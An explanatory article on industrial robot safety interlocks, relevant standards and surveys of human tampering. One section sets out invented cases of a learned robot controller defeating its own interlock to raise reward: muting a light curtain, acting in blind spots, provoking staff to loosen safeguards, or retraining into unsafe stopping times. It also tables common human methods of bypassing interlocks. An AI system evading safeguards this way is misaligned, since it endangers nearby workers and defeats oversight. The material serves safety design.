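# Can robots that learn be kept from defeating their own safety interlocks?

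## How a robot safety interlock works and what it means to defeat one

An industrial robot is a programmable machine, usually a jointed arm, that moves parts or tools in a factory. Many are strong and fast enough to kill, so factories surround them with safeguards. One of the most common is the interlock. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the international standard for interlocks, defines one as a device that keeps the dangerous parts of a machine's work from running in stated circumstances, usually for as long as a guard is open. A typical example is a switch on a gate that lets the robot run while the gate is shut and stops it when somebody opens the gate. In wider use, the term also covers light curtains and other devices that stop a machine when a person comes too close. The wider sense is more useful because all these devices produce the same kind of stop.

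Engineers developed interlocks for machines that repeat a fixed program. Some robots now run on software that learned by trial and error, or on large models trained on text and images. Such software can behave in ways no engineer programmed, and training can also shape how it behaves around interlocks. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, warns in *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety* that artificial intelligence lets robots change their programming in response to sensor input, and that this can bring new hazards. Whether interlocks still protect people from such robots depends first on what an interlock physically does.

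### From a broken beam to a motor without power

In an example cell, a robot arm lifts metal castings off a conveyor and stacks them on a rack. A fence closes three sides of the cell. A light curtain guards the fourth, which is open so that a worker can wheel full racks away. The curtain consists of two upright posts, one with a column of infrared emitters and the other with matching receivers. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) divides this kind of safeguard into detection, evaluation and reaction, which fits almost any interlock.

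When the worker steps forward and a leg blocks a beam, the curtain's output switches off. Designers deliberately chose this over an output that switches on when something blocks the light. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a handbook from the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, analyses a simple light barrier that keeps a positive voltage on its output only while light reaches the receiver. A blocked beam takes the voltage to zero. So does a cut cable, so this common fault stops the robot. The dangerous failure is a voltage that persists when no light arrives. The control system tests for it by briefly switching off the light source and checking that the voltage drops.

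A safety controller, a small computer with a short, fixed program, evaluates the curtain's signal. If the signal disappears, the controller withdraws the arm's permission to run and keeps it withdrawn until somebody presses a reset button. The curtain, the controller and the parts that follow are all safety-rated, which means their makers designed and assessed them to a functional safety standard, with a stated limit on how often they may fail dangerously.

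To stop the arm, the safety controller opens two contactors, which are heavy electrical switches in the supply to the arm's motors. A current in a coil holds each contactor closed. When the controller cuts that current, both contactors open and the motors lose power. The Korean manufacturer Doosan Robotics explains in *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction* that each axis keeps turning from inertia when the power is cut, so the brakes must engage at the same time.

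Because stopping takes time, the curtain has to stand some way off from the arm. The standard ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance as

S = K × T + C

where K is an approach speed, 1,600 millimetres per second for a walking person, and T is the total time from broken beam to standstill. C allows for how far a hand can get through the curtain before a beam breaks. It equals 8 × (d − 14), where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. Suppose that the arm in the example cell stops in 0.3 seconds and the curtain detects anything 30 millimetres across. Then C is 128 millimetres and S is 608. The electronics use up little of that time. In a test cell that Ding and colleagues built, the light curtain, the input module and the safety controller together needed between 30 and 61 milliseconds. With a wired arm most of the remainder is mechanical, so it grows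 with the arm's speed and load.

The program that moves the arm has no part in any of this. It runs on the robot's own controller, computes where each joint should go next and sends commands to the motor drives. The contactors sit upstream of the drives. Whatever the program commands after they open, the motors have no power to carry it out, and the program has no connection through which it could close them again. According to Hauke and colleagues, functional safety standards generally call for this separation of safety functions from everything else a machine does, in software as well as hardware. (A safety function is one whose failure would at once raise the risk of injury, such as stopping when a beam breaks.)

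They also accept that full separation sometimes has drawbacks, in which case the designer must at least define the interfaces and control what can pass across them. In one of their worked examples, which lacks full separation, a single microcontroller handles the light barrier and also runs other machine functions, while a watchdog circuit can cut off the motor if the microcontroller malfunctions. The motion program and the safety chain may therefore be connected in some robot cells, so each cell has to be checked.

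The second contactor is there because contacts can weld together under heavy current, and a welded contactor stays closed whatever the safety controller does. With two in series, either one can cut the power. Hauke and colleagues describe this as characteristic of the more demanding designs, in which no single fault removes the safety function. But the second contactor is useful only if the first fault is detected before another occurs. An example emergency-stop circuit published by Siemens checks for this at restart and prevents the machine from starting unless both contactors have opened. Duplication gives less protection against causes that disable both channels together, such as overheating or a shared design mistake.

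### Gates, emergency stops and stop categories

Most cells also have a gate for maintenance. If the gate is interlocked, a switch detects whether it is closed and feeds the same chain. According to *Design and Selection of Interlocking Devices in Accordance with EN ISO 14119* (Görnemann, 2016), a guide from the sensor maker SICK, the interlock blocks start-up while the gate is open and stops a moving robot if somebody opens the gate. The distance rule applies here too. If the gate is so close that a person could reach the arm before it stops, the gate needs a lock that holds until the motion has ended. Mechanical switches must also have positive opening, which means that rigid parts force the contacts apart as the gate opens, so the circuit breaks even if the contacts have welded together.

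An emergency stop, the red button on a machine, can act on the same contactors, but it works only after a person notices the danger and presses it, so standards treat it as a supplement to guards and light curtains.

The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories, only one of which cuts the power at once. The table lists each category with the uses that Universal Robots, a Danish maker of robot arms, assigns to it.

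| Stop category | How the arm stops | Power afterwards | Use on Universal Robots' arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes at once and the brakes act | Off | A safety limit exceeded, or a fault |
| 1 | The motors brake the arm under control | Off once the arm is still | Emergency stop |
| 2 | The motors brake the arm under control | On, holding position | Safeguard stop, for example from a light curtain |

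Makers differ over which stop category to use. ABB's *Safety manual for robot* lets the installer choose category 0 or 1 for a protective stop. In Universal Robots' *Glossary*, a category 0 stop is an "uncontrolled" stop in which every joint brakes as hard as it can and the arm may leave its programmed path. A category 1 stop keeps the arm on its path, but the motors and control software must keep working until the braking ends. Designers guard against their failure with a safety-rated monitor. In one version that Hauke and colleagues describe, the monitor cuts power after a fixed time, whatever the motor has done.

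Category 2 depends on monitoring for longer, because the motors could move the arm at any moment. OSHA describes it as a monitored standstill in which any movement triggers an immediate stop. The robot can also resume by itself once the sensors show that nobody is inside. This saves time and wear, and it makes protection rely more on sensors and logic.

Category 0 stops rely on the machine being safe once its power is gone. Ding and colleagues call such a machine fail-passive. An arm with its brakes on stays where it is without energy or computation, and no software fault can disturb it, whereas a walking robot falls over. Much of engineers' confidence in interlocks comes from this property. The last step of the chain is simple enough to be very reliable, and it works the same way however complicated the software above it becomes.

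### Controllers that learn

In a conventional cell, a technician programs the arm by using a hand-held teach pendant to move it through a series of positions, which the robot then repeats. OSHA notes that the motion is predictable as long as the workpieces and surroundings stay the same, although a complex program may contain rare movements that surprise people.

A learned controller, or policy, is a mathematical function, now usually a neural network, with no such list of positions. It turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. Training sets the many internal numbers on which its behaviour depends, and an engineer usually cannot tell from reading them what the arm will do in a situation that nobody has tried.

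Reinforcement learning is one way to train such a controller. The engineer writes a rule that awards a numerical reward, say one point for each casting stacked on the rack. The controller starts out with more or less random movements, usually in a simulation, where mistakes are cheap. After each batch of attempts an algorithm adjusts the internal numbers so that the actions which led to more reward become more probable. The quantity it tries to raise is the total reward over time, commonly written

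r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive moments and γ is a number slightly below one, which makes later rewards count a little less. After a great many rounds the random movements have turned into competent stacking.

That sum includes safety only if the engineer adds it. Otherwise, if the arm stacks a casting every ten seconds and each stop lasts a minute, a stop lowers the sum by six points, and nothing in the sum reflects the stop's purpose.

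Other robots are directed by a language model, a network trained on enormous quantities of text and often images. In some designs, the model receives an instruction such as "clear the conveyor" and writes a plan or a short program, which conventional software then carries out. In others, a single network takes the instruction and the camera picture and produces the motor commands itself. The model may never have been trained in this cell or given points for castings. Its actions depend on the wording of the request and on its general training, which may well have included manuals for light curtains and advice on bypassing them. Depending on how the integrator connects it, it may also be able to change software settings or send messages to staff, which a controller that only outputs joint movements cannot do.

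### Four routes of defeat

ISO defines defeat as a "reasonably foreseeable action, either manually or by using readily available objects", that makes an interlock inoperative or bypasses it, so that people use the machine without the necessary protection or in a way its designer did not intend. The objects it lists include screws, coins, adhesive tape and wire. The committee plainly had a person in mind. A slightly broader definition works better for robots that learn. To defeat an interlock is to make it inoperative or bypass it, so that the machine runs without the protection its designer intended. This definition leaves open who or what defeats the interlock, and it covers cases in which the device itself keeps working. An interlock in the cell with the castings could be defeated in four ways, and the example given for each is invented.

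One way to defeat an interlock is to alter the safeguard. Suppose that pallets of castings enter the cell through the light curtain. To let them pass, the safety controller briefly mutes, or ignores, the curtain whenever sensors on the conveyor detect a pallet. During training, the arm happens to push a pallet back against those sensors. The curtain stays muted, so no stops occur, more castings reach the rack, and the arm learns to repeat the push. The arm has changed the physical conditions that the safety controller responds to, without sending it a forbidden command. Keeping the safety controller's wiring and software separate from the arm's does not prevent this, but a time limit on muting probably would.

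Another way to defeat an interlock is to act where the safeguard does not detect. Every detector has blind spots. *Electro-sensitive protective devices*, by the sensor maker Leuze, warns that people who have stepped right through a light curtain can stand undetected behind it, and that shiny surfaces nearby can reflect the beams so that an object goes unnoticed. In the example cell, the quickest way to the rack is a high swing that carries long castings above the top beam and out over the aisle where people walk, without breaking any beam. The usual remedy is a limiting device, which OSHA defines as a device that restricts the space a robot can reach and is independent of the robot's programs. It helps only if the installer has set the boundary in the right place.

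The robot's behavior may also lead people to switch the safeguard off or loosen it. Suppose the arm's fastest path passes within a few centimetres of the light curtain, and twenty times a shift a casting clips a beam and stops the arm. Even with the stops, this path earns more reward than a slower one would. But a worker has to walk over and press reset each time, and after a week a technician who is behind on output sets the safety controller to ignore the lowest beams. ISO (2007), in an amendment to an earlier edition of its interlock standard, cited research that operators often try to defeat interlocks on guards. No technical fix for this route is as simple as a time limit or a boundary.

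Finally, a controller can make the stop unsafe or unavailable. The installer measured a stopping time of 0.3 seconds and mounted the curtain 608 millimetres from the arm's reach. Later the company retrains the controller, and the arm now carries two castings at once and swings them faster, so it needs 0.5 seconds to stop. The formula would now require 928 millimetres. When a person walks in, the beam breaks and the contactors open as they should, but at the walking speed the formula assumes, the person reaches the arm 0.2 seconds before it stops. The stop is also unsafe if the arm holds its load so that losing power drops it on somebody. Safety-rated speed limits would remove part of the problem, but they do not account for a heavier load.

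The controller in these examples need not intend anything, or even represent the curtain as a safeguard. It may take any of the four routes simply because doing so raised its reward. A language model may instead do so because it carried out an instruction too literally. Engineers sometimes write fixed programs with the same faults, but a fixed program doesn't change after an inspector passes it. Training, by contrast, is a search through possible behaviours, and if stops reduce reward, the search can find ways to avoid them.

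Several kinds of evidence bear on how often a learning robot defeats its interlock in practice, and whether ordinary safeguards hold when it does. Standards and reliability calculations set out what designers assume, and surveys and accident investigations record what has happened around conventional machines. Theory, simulations and tests on real robots deal with learned controllers directly, while the law determines what a manufacturer must demonstrate before selling one.

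## What robot safety standards require and what they assume

An integrator, the company that assembles a robot cell for a factory, works mainly from two standards. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and ISO 13849-1 covers the reliability of safety functions on machines of any kind. Committees of engineers wrote both from long experience of how machines fail and how people get hurt. Neither is a study of robots that learn, but both are useful evidence because the requirements show what the engineers worried about and the inputs to their calculations show what they assumed.

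### The 2025 edition of ISO 10218

Part 1 of ISO 10218, *Industrial robots* (ISO, 2025), covers the arm and its controller as they leave the robot maker. Part 2, *Industrial robot applications and robot cells* (ISO, 2025), covers the finished installation. The two parts replace editions from 2011. The revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), so much of the work probably predates the first robots directed by large language models. Neither part's table of contents lists a clause on machine learning. The EU listed both parts as harmonised on 7 September 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, so a maker who follows them may presume that a machine meets the legal requirements they cover.

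In *Warning! Explicit Content*, Nelson Shea (2025), who led the working group, says the main change is that the standard is more explicit, and that a careful reader could have inferred many of the new requirements from the old text. The 2011 edition of Part 1 required a few safety functions, and the new one requires more than twenty. Its clauses cover the emergency stop, the protective stop (the kind a light curtain triggers), speed limits, monitored standstill, and limits on the arm's stopping time and distance.

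In the cell with the castings, retraining lengthened the stop from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. A safety-rated stopping-time limit of 0.3 seconds would have prevented the arm from continuing to run at a speed from which it needed longer to stop. But the limit depends on the robot having accurate information about what it is carrying. Both parts of the standard have a clause on setting the payload. If a technician entered the weight of one casting and the policy has learned to carry two, the setting is too low.

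Part 2 also gives each safety function a default performance level (PL), graded from a to e, with e the most reliable. IBF Solutions lists PL d for the protective stop and for reduced speed (at most 250 millimetres per second), and PL c for the emergency stop. A designer may depart from the default only after a more thorough risk assessment.

Part 1 sorts robots into two classes. In a Class I robot, the moving parts weigh no more than 10 kilograms, the tool cannot exceed 250 millimetres per second, and the arm cannot press with more than 50 newtons. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, stress that these must be the arm's own physical limits, not limits imposed by a safety function. Safety functions on a Class I robot need only PL b, which a single channel without monitoring can reach. Every other robot is Class II and generally needs PL d. The Class I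 definition suits learned controllers well because no policy can make the arm exceed its physical limits. But it covers only very weak robots, and IBF Solutions expects the vast majority of robots to fall into Class II.

Both parts of the standard have new cybersecurity requirements. ISO limits these to matters that affect robot safety, and the clause in Part 1 takes up less than a page. The relevant risk here is that a person or program changes the safety settings over a network. The safety specification template from IFA (2017), the institute behind the handbook by Hauke and colleagues, includes a line on protecting these settings against tampering, for example with a key switch or a code. A code protects the settings from a language model with access to the factory network only if people keep the code where the model cannot read it.

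### Keeping people at a distance

In the last section the formula S = K × T + C put the light curtain 608 millimetres from the arm's reach. ISO revised this rule, ISO 13855, in 2024. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the new form as

S = K × T + D + Z

where D replaces C as the allowance for reaching past the safeguard, and Z is a margin for such things as measurement error and weakening brakes. T now includes a tolerance, and an installer who measures it must use the longest of ten measurements.

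For the same fixed arm, take T as 0.33 seconds, which is the old 0.3 plus a tolerance of 0.03, and suppose that D stays at 128 millimetres and Z is 20. The calculation starts with K at 2,000 millimetres per second, the speed of a reaching hand, and gives 808 millimetres. Since that is more than 500, the designer may use walking speed, 1,600 millimetres per second, instead:

S = 1,600 × 0.33 + 128 + 20 = 676 millimetres

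Ten measurements show how much the brakes vary from one stop to the next. They show how much the controller varies only if the installer tests the fastest motion and heaviest load the controller will ever produce. The installer can get that speed and load from a fixed program, but with a learned policy has to guess them or impose them through safety-rated limits.

Part 2 of ISO 10218 also covers applications where people and robots share a space. Most of this material comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification. ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a whole application can be made safe for people to share a space with. An arm that is harmless holding a sponge may be dangerous holding a knife. There are three methods for sharing a space: hand-guided control lets a person lead the arm, speed and separation monitoring keeps the person and the robot apart, and power and force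 limiting allows them to touch.

In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the person, and the robot slows down or stops as the gap closes. The robot's own movement towards the person therefore counts. Part 2 has an annex on the distance required, and ISO 13855 has gained a related calculation, which BSI's *BS EN ISO 13855:2024* (2024) describes as meant for mobile applications in which the person's direction of approach is unknown. Pilz gives the extra distance as

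M = v × T − (d/2) × t² + (a/2) × r²

where v is the machine's speed at the outset, d its deceleration, t the time it takes to brake, a the acceleration it might still have in hand, and r the response time of the safety controls. Consider a tool that moves at its top speed of 1,000 millimetres per second and brakes at 4,000 millimetres per second squared. If the controls respond in 0.05 seconds and braking takes 0.25, then M is 300 − 125, or 175 millimetres. The formula uses the acceleration that the machine could produce and not the one its program intends, which is the right approach for a learned controller. The speed needs the same treatment. If v comes from watching the robot during commissioning, a retrained policy can exceed it.

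### Limiting the force of contact

Power and force limiting does without a fence, so the designer has to keep any contact below a limit for pressure and another for force. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), from the German accident insurers, contains the table of limits that ISO/TS 15066 adopted. These are some of them:

| Part of the body | Clamping pressure, N/cm² | Clamping force, N | Force in a free knock, N |
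|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 110 to 130 | 130 | No value |
| Chest | 120 to 170 | 140 | 280 |
| Hands and fingers | 190 to 300 | 140 | 280 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 to 250 | 220 | 440 |

The pressure limits come from an experiment on 100 volunteers, in which researchers recorded the pressure at which each of 29 points on the body began to hurt. Each limit is the third quartile of the results, so about three quarters of the volunteers felt pain at or below it. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are set below the level that causes the lowest grade of injury on a standard scale. When the person is free to recoil, pressure and force may reach twice the limits for clamping, except at the head.

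In practice, contact usually reaches the pressure limit before the force limit. An edge that touches the back of a hand over half a square centimetre reaches the pressure limit of 190 newtons per square centimetre at a force of 95 newtons, below the force limit of 140. DGUV therefore considers large, angular or heavy workpieces unsuitable for this method, which would rule out the castings.

It is less clear how far these limits depend on the motion program. When integrators measure contact forces, DGUV tells them to disregard any speed or force limit that is not a safety function, and to switch it off or assume the worst case. The safety argument then does not rely on the program. But in the same guidance, DGUV describes the robot's paths as "decisive factors", recommends paths that keep large movements away from sensitive parts of the body, and lets integrators measure only a few contact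 situations if they have planned the paths well. A learned policy has no list of paths from which to choose those situations. DGUV also calls for new measurements after a program change, which would include every retraining of the policy.

### How ISO 13849-1 grades a safety function

The designer first works out which performance level (PL) a safety function needs, based on whether the injury would be serious, whether people are exposed often or for long, and whether they could get out of the way. A blow from the arm in the castings cell could kill, and nobody could reliably dodge it. If a worker goes in once an hour for two minutes, exposure is low, because IFA counts it as high only above one visit every 15 minutes or a twentieth of the operating time. The safety function therefore needs PL d, but it would need PL e if visits were frequent enough to count as high exposure.

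The designer then has to show that the actual circuit is good enough, as measured by PFHD, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. The table gives the PFHD bands from IFA, with the upper end of each converted into years of continuous running.

| Performance level | PFHD, per hour | Average time to a dangerous failure, at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years |
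| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |

Four properties of the circuit determine the PFHD. The first is its category, which describes how the circuit behaves when faults occur. Categories B and 1 have a single channel and depend on the quality of their components. Category 2 adds equipment that tests the channel at intervals. In categories 3 and 4, no single fault may disable the safety function, so designers nearly always use two channels. Category 4 also requires that a build-up of undetected faults not disable the safety function.

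Next comes the mean time to dangerous failure of each channel. For parts that wear, such as contactors, makers state the number of switching cycles by which a tenth of them will have failed dangerously, written B10D. If n is the number of cycles per year,

mean time to dangerous failure = B10D / (0.1 × n)

Suppose the contactors in the castings cell have a B10D of one million cycles and the arm stops twenty times a shift, three shifts a day, every day of the year. Then n is 21,900 and the result is 457 years. This is an average over many contactors early in their lives, and nobody expects any one of them to last that long.

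Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the circuit's own tests detect. At 99 percent coverage, a channel that fails dangerously once in 100 years has an undetected dangerous failure once in 10,000 years. The last property is resistance to common-cause failure, in which a single event, such as a voltage surge, disables both channels at once. Designers score this resistance on a checklist that gives points for measures against such events, and they need at least 65 points.

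Software for the safety function has to meet separate requirements, which do not enter the calculation of the probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFHD). The calculation also includes nothing about the motion program.

### An emergency stop in numbers

Siemens published a calculation of this kind for an emergency stop with a safety controller and two contactors, and Ding and colleagues reproduce it. It follows the same division into detection, evaluation and reaction as the light-curtain chain:

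| Stage | PFHD, per hour |
|---|---|
| Detection: the emergency stop button | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Evaluation: input module, safety controller, output module | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction: two contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | about 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ |

The stages' dangerous failure rates add up, because a dangerous failure in any stage disables the stop. The total is below the lower limit of the band for PL e, the highest grade, so the circuit gets PL e. The electronics account for two thirds of the total.

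A rate of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour works out to one in about 136 million hours, or 15,500 years of continuous running. If 15,500 factories each had one such circuit, about one circuit a year would fail dangerously. Over the twenty years designers normally plan for, a single circuit has about a 0.13 percent chance of failing this way. The failure can hurt someone only if a person needs the stop before anyone finds the fault.

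These figures are less precise than they look. Ding and colleagues also give results under a parallel standard, IEC 62061, cautiously assuming that a tenth of dangerous failures affect both channels. The contactors' dangerous failure rate is then five times higher, and the total is 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one dangerous failure in about 9,200 years. Under either standard, hardware failure is a very small part of the risk from a well-built stop.

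That makes design errors relatively more important. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that in one cell out of a hundred the arm can reach the sensors that mute its light curtain. Such cells would be nearly eight times as common as cells in which a circuit like Siemens' fails within twenty years, and a better contactor would not correct the design error.

### What the standards take for granted

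The calculations divide failures into random and systematic ones. The PFHD covers random failures of parts. Systematic failures come from a built-in cause, such as a mistake in the specification, which remains until somebody corrects it. IFA warns that if a designer overlooks something fundamental, even the best failure figures are of no benefit. A learned controller does not make a relay more likely to fail at random, so the random part of the calculation still holds. The arm that pushes a pallet against the muting sensors exploits a systematic failure. Engineers guard against systematic failures with reviews, tests and documentation, which work well on mistakes already present at the time. During later training, the robot may find a gap that the reviewers missed, or one that did not matter until its behaviour changed.

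The calculations also assume that the controller's behaviour doesn't affect the failure rate, though it can affect even the hardware's. If the policy drifts into tripping the light curtain every five minutes, the contactors switch 105,000 times a year and their mean time to dangerous failure drops from 457 years to 95. They reach their makers' figure of one million cycles after nine and a half years, so the factory should replace them well before the planned twenty. Frequent stops are a further problem for category 2 circuits, which IFA requires either to test themselves whenever the safety function has to act or, as a rule, to run a hundred tests for each time it acts. Under the second option, twenty stops a shift require a test every 14 seconds, and one stop every five minutes requires a test every three seconds. Ferraro and colleagues point out that the new ISO 10218 allows category 2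 designs for PL d. These problems are manageable if someone counts the stops and compares them with the number in the design file.

Under these standards, misuse is something people do. ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse in terms of predictable human behaviour, and Part 2 of ISO 10218 covers misuse that the integrator could reasonably foresee. IFA counts the defeat of safeguards as misuse, and the interlock standard ISO 14119 deals with it in detail. Nothing in this guidance prompts an integrator to ask how the robot arm could interfere with the sensors, for example with a pallet. The assumption that misuse is human doesn't cover a learned controller, but correcting for this takes little extra work. The risk assessment can include the robot as a possible source of tampering and examine everything it can reach, block or send messages to.

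A more serious difficulty is that the integrator has to know the task. ISO defines a robot application as a machine that includes the workpieces and the task program, so the integrator has to assess the program too. This is still feasible for a policy that was trained once, frozen and used on one kind of casting, though nobody can list its movements. If the company retrains the policy every week, the integrator has a different machine to assess every week. If a language model writes a new program for each request, the task does not yet exist at the time of the assessment. The integrator can repeat the assessment after every change, which would soon become impractical, or assess the worst that the robot could do within its safety-rated limits. The second option is sound, but the limits then have to suit the robot's worst behaviour rather than its usual behaviour, which gives up some of the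 performance that made the learned controller attractive.

Finally, most of these requirements assume that cutting the power makes a machine safe, though the engineers knew there were exceptions. IFA asks for additional brakes or valves where gravity could move a machine part after the power is cut, and recommends considering loss of power separately. The safety distances in ISO 13855 do not cover objects falling under gravity (ISO, 2024). On an arm bolted to the floor, a learned controller affects whether cutting the power is safe mainly through how firmly it grips a load, such as a casting, and what it is holding the load over at the time. A gripper that stays closed without power removes much of this risk. Ding and colleagues' walking robot needs power to stay upright. Its reaction stage uses a balancing program in place of the two contactors, and they could find no PFHD for that stage.

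### Whether engineers ever trusted the motion program

Many safety engineers would say that learned controllers change very little, because the standards have never relied on the motion program for safety. Ordinary robot programs have bugs, technicians edit them under pressure, and a faulty controller can send an arm in any direction at full speed. A robot cell that protects people from these failures should also protect them from a learned policy, which can only command movements the same motors could already make.

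Much in the standards supports this. A well-behaved program does not improve the PFHD. Class I depends on what the arm can physically do, and force measurements have to leave out any limit that is not safety-rated. The reply seems correct to me for ordinary movement in a fenced cell with a locked gate and a safety-rated boundary on the arm's reach, where a learned controller adds little risk to people outside the fence.

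The reply is weaker where the safety assessment depends indirectly on the motion program, as it can in the choice of performance level. IFA explains that a designer may lower the required level by one step if a hazardous event is improbable. Going from PL d to PL c triples the permitted rate of dangerous failure. One possible justification is the reliability of the ordinary, non-safety control system, which means judging, for instance, how likely a standard controller is to start a drive unexpectedly. Another is a good accident record on comparable machines with the same safeguards. A new learned policy has no such record, and an engineer cannot vouch for its reliability in the way the rule intends, so an integrator who uses one should not claim the reduction.

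Learning can also undermine a safeguard by invalidating the figures that people take from watching the robot work, such as its stopping time, its usual load, the contact situations worth measuring and the places a pallet can end up. With a fixed program, these figures stay accurate until somebody edits it. An integrator can find them by asking, for each figure in the risk assessment, what would keep it accurate if the program changed overnight. In the castings cell, the fence and contactors would be unaffected, but the stopping time of 0.3 seconds would not be guaranteed unless the arm has a safety-rated limit on it and the correct payload setting.

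## How often people defeat interlocks, and designs that resist it

The committees that wrote the standards had good reason to think of misuse as something people do, because people often defeat interlocks. The most detailed study comes from Germany's accident insurers, which inspect factories and pay for injuries. Their inspectors kept reporting serious accidents on machines with disabled safeguards, but the accident statistics had no category for tampering. In *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) set out to estimate how common tampering was in metalworking companies and to learn why people did it.

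### Surveys in Germany and Britain

The full report, from the federation that later became DGUV, draws on 940 short questionnaires, about two thirds of them from inspectors and safety specialists. On average, the respondents estimated that people had permanently or temporarily defeated almost 37 percent of the safeguards on machines. The companies' own safety specialists put it at just under a third.

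Inspectors also filled in a longer form whenever they found a defeated safeguard on a visit or an employee pointed one out, which produced 202 cases. Defeating the safeguard took 12 minutes on average, and in about three quarters of the cases nobody had to make or buy anything. In 90 percent, somebody could have restored the safeguard quickly. Yet when workers had defeated one for a particular task, such as setting up the machine, they left it defeated during normal production in 69 percent of cases.

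People defeated safeguards mainly to save time. In the short questionnaires, 43 percent of the reasons people volunteered concerned faster work, deadlines or output. Of those asked at the machines, about a quarter mentioned speed, and about as many wanted a better view of the work. Some workers had little choice, because 60 of the 100 machines on which people had defeated a safeguard for automatic operation offered no safe way to do the manual work that production required.

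Operators also thought the practice fairly harmless. They rated its danger at 2.5 on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.2. The report attributes the habit to reinforcement, meaning that behaviour becomes more likely when it brings a benefit and nothing bad follows. An operator who saves time over many shifts without an accident comes to believe that there will never be one.

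The 37 percent is an average of opinions, and nobody counted safeguards to check it. The 202 cases are better evidence of how and why people tamper, but they cannot show how often, because inspectors used the form only where they already knew of a defeated safeguard. The cases probably also over-represent visible tampering, because an inspector can see a bridged switch but has to analyse software to find a change in it. Software changes made up only 3 percent of the recorded methods. Makers of gate switches said privately that they sold far more actuators, the part that goes on the gate, than switches, which is a clue to tampering that does not depend on what factories admit.

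A newer survey suggests some improvement. In DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024), 839 volunteers, mostly safety professionals, estimated that 27.2 percent of machines had a defeated safeguard, including 10 percent with one permanently defeated. More than half thought that tampering had declined over the past ten years. But the 27.2 percent figure isn't directly comparable with the older one, because it is a share of machines in all industries rather than a share of safeguards in metalworking. For wood and metal companies alone, the new estimate was 39.6 percent of machines. That is compatible with a real decline, since a machine with several safeguards counts if even one is defeated, but the size of any decline is unknown.

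Some 45 percent of the volunteers said that people frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, such as interlocked gates, but only 15 percent said so of light barriers and similar devices. DGUV attributes the difference to these devices getting in the way less. Half of the volunteers knew of a case in which a manager knew about the tampering.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) commissioned a smaller study of computer-controlled machine tools. HSE's *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks* reports that both managers and operators regarded tampering as the norm, but cautions that the results may not hold for the whole industry. In *How to design machine guards to deter defeating of interlocks*, Procter reports operators' complaints that metal chips marked the viewing panels until nobody could see through them, and that some workpieces did not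 fit behind the guard. Experienced operators believed they could work safely without guards if they kept their distance and ran the machine slowly. Dyson (2015), in *Machinery interlock standard changes*, writes that HSE has seen tampering recur in the same companies, and that some operators reportedly continue despite enforcement.

### How ISO 14119 makes tampering harder

ISO 14119, the interlock standard, is meant to reduce both the opportunity and the motive to tamper. Its third edition appeared in 2024, and Europe adopted it unchanged in 2025. The standard distinguishes five types of interlocking device, partly by whether the actuator is coded, meaning that the switch responds only to an actuator with the right shape or signal. The last column of the table gives an example of how each type can be defeated.

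| Type | How it works | Example | A simple way to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contact, no code | A cam on the hinge presses a switch as the gate opens | Unscrew the switch |
| 2 | Contact, coded | A shaped metal tongue on the gate enters the switch | Insert a spare tongue |
| 3 | No contact, no code | A sensor detects metal on the gate | Tape metal over the sensor |
| 4 | No contact, coded | The switch reads a radio tag on the gate | Move the tag to the switch |
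| 5 | Trapped key | One key serves both the power switch and the gate | Use a copy of the key |

ISO classes an interlock switch's coding as low if there are at most nine different codes, medium if there are 10 to 1,000, and high if there are more. Dyson gives magnetic switches as an example of low coding and uniquely coded radio tags as an example of high coding. A spare actuator from another gate may well operate a switch with low coding, but it will not operate one that responds only to a single tag.

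A trapped-key system makes people carry out steps in a set order. Suppose the castings cell has one. The worker can take the key out of the power switch only after turning the power off. The same key opens the gate, and the gate's lock holds it while the gate is open, so nobody can turn the power back on. The lock can also release a second key, which the worker carries inside. Until that key is back in the lock, the first one stays trapped, even if a colleague shuts the gate. The system depends on there being no other copies of the keys, and ISO counts uncontrolled spare and master keys among the "readily available objects" that people use for tampering.

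Coding would have prevented only a minority of the German cases. The report gives the commonest methods as shares of 126 answers:

| What people did | Share of answers | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Took the actuator off the gate and left it in the switch | 31.7% | Fixing the actuator permanently |
| Used some other object as the actuator | 18.3% | Coding |
| Removed the switch | 16.7% | Fixing the switch permanently |
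| Removed a fixed guard | 8.7% | Fastenings that resist ordinary tools |
| Inserted a spare actuator | 6.4% | High coding |
| Changed the software | 3.2% | Access codes and checks on settings |

Coding makes it harder to use substitutes and spares, which together account for a quarter of the answers. Permanently fixing the switch and the actuator addresses methods that account for nearly half. The 2013 edition's table of measures, which Görnemann reproduces, lists non-detachable fixing of the actuator as "mandatory" for coded switches at every level of coding, because even a unique tag is useless once somebody has unscrewed it and taped it to the switch.

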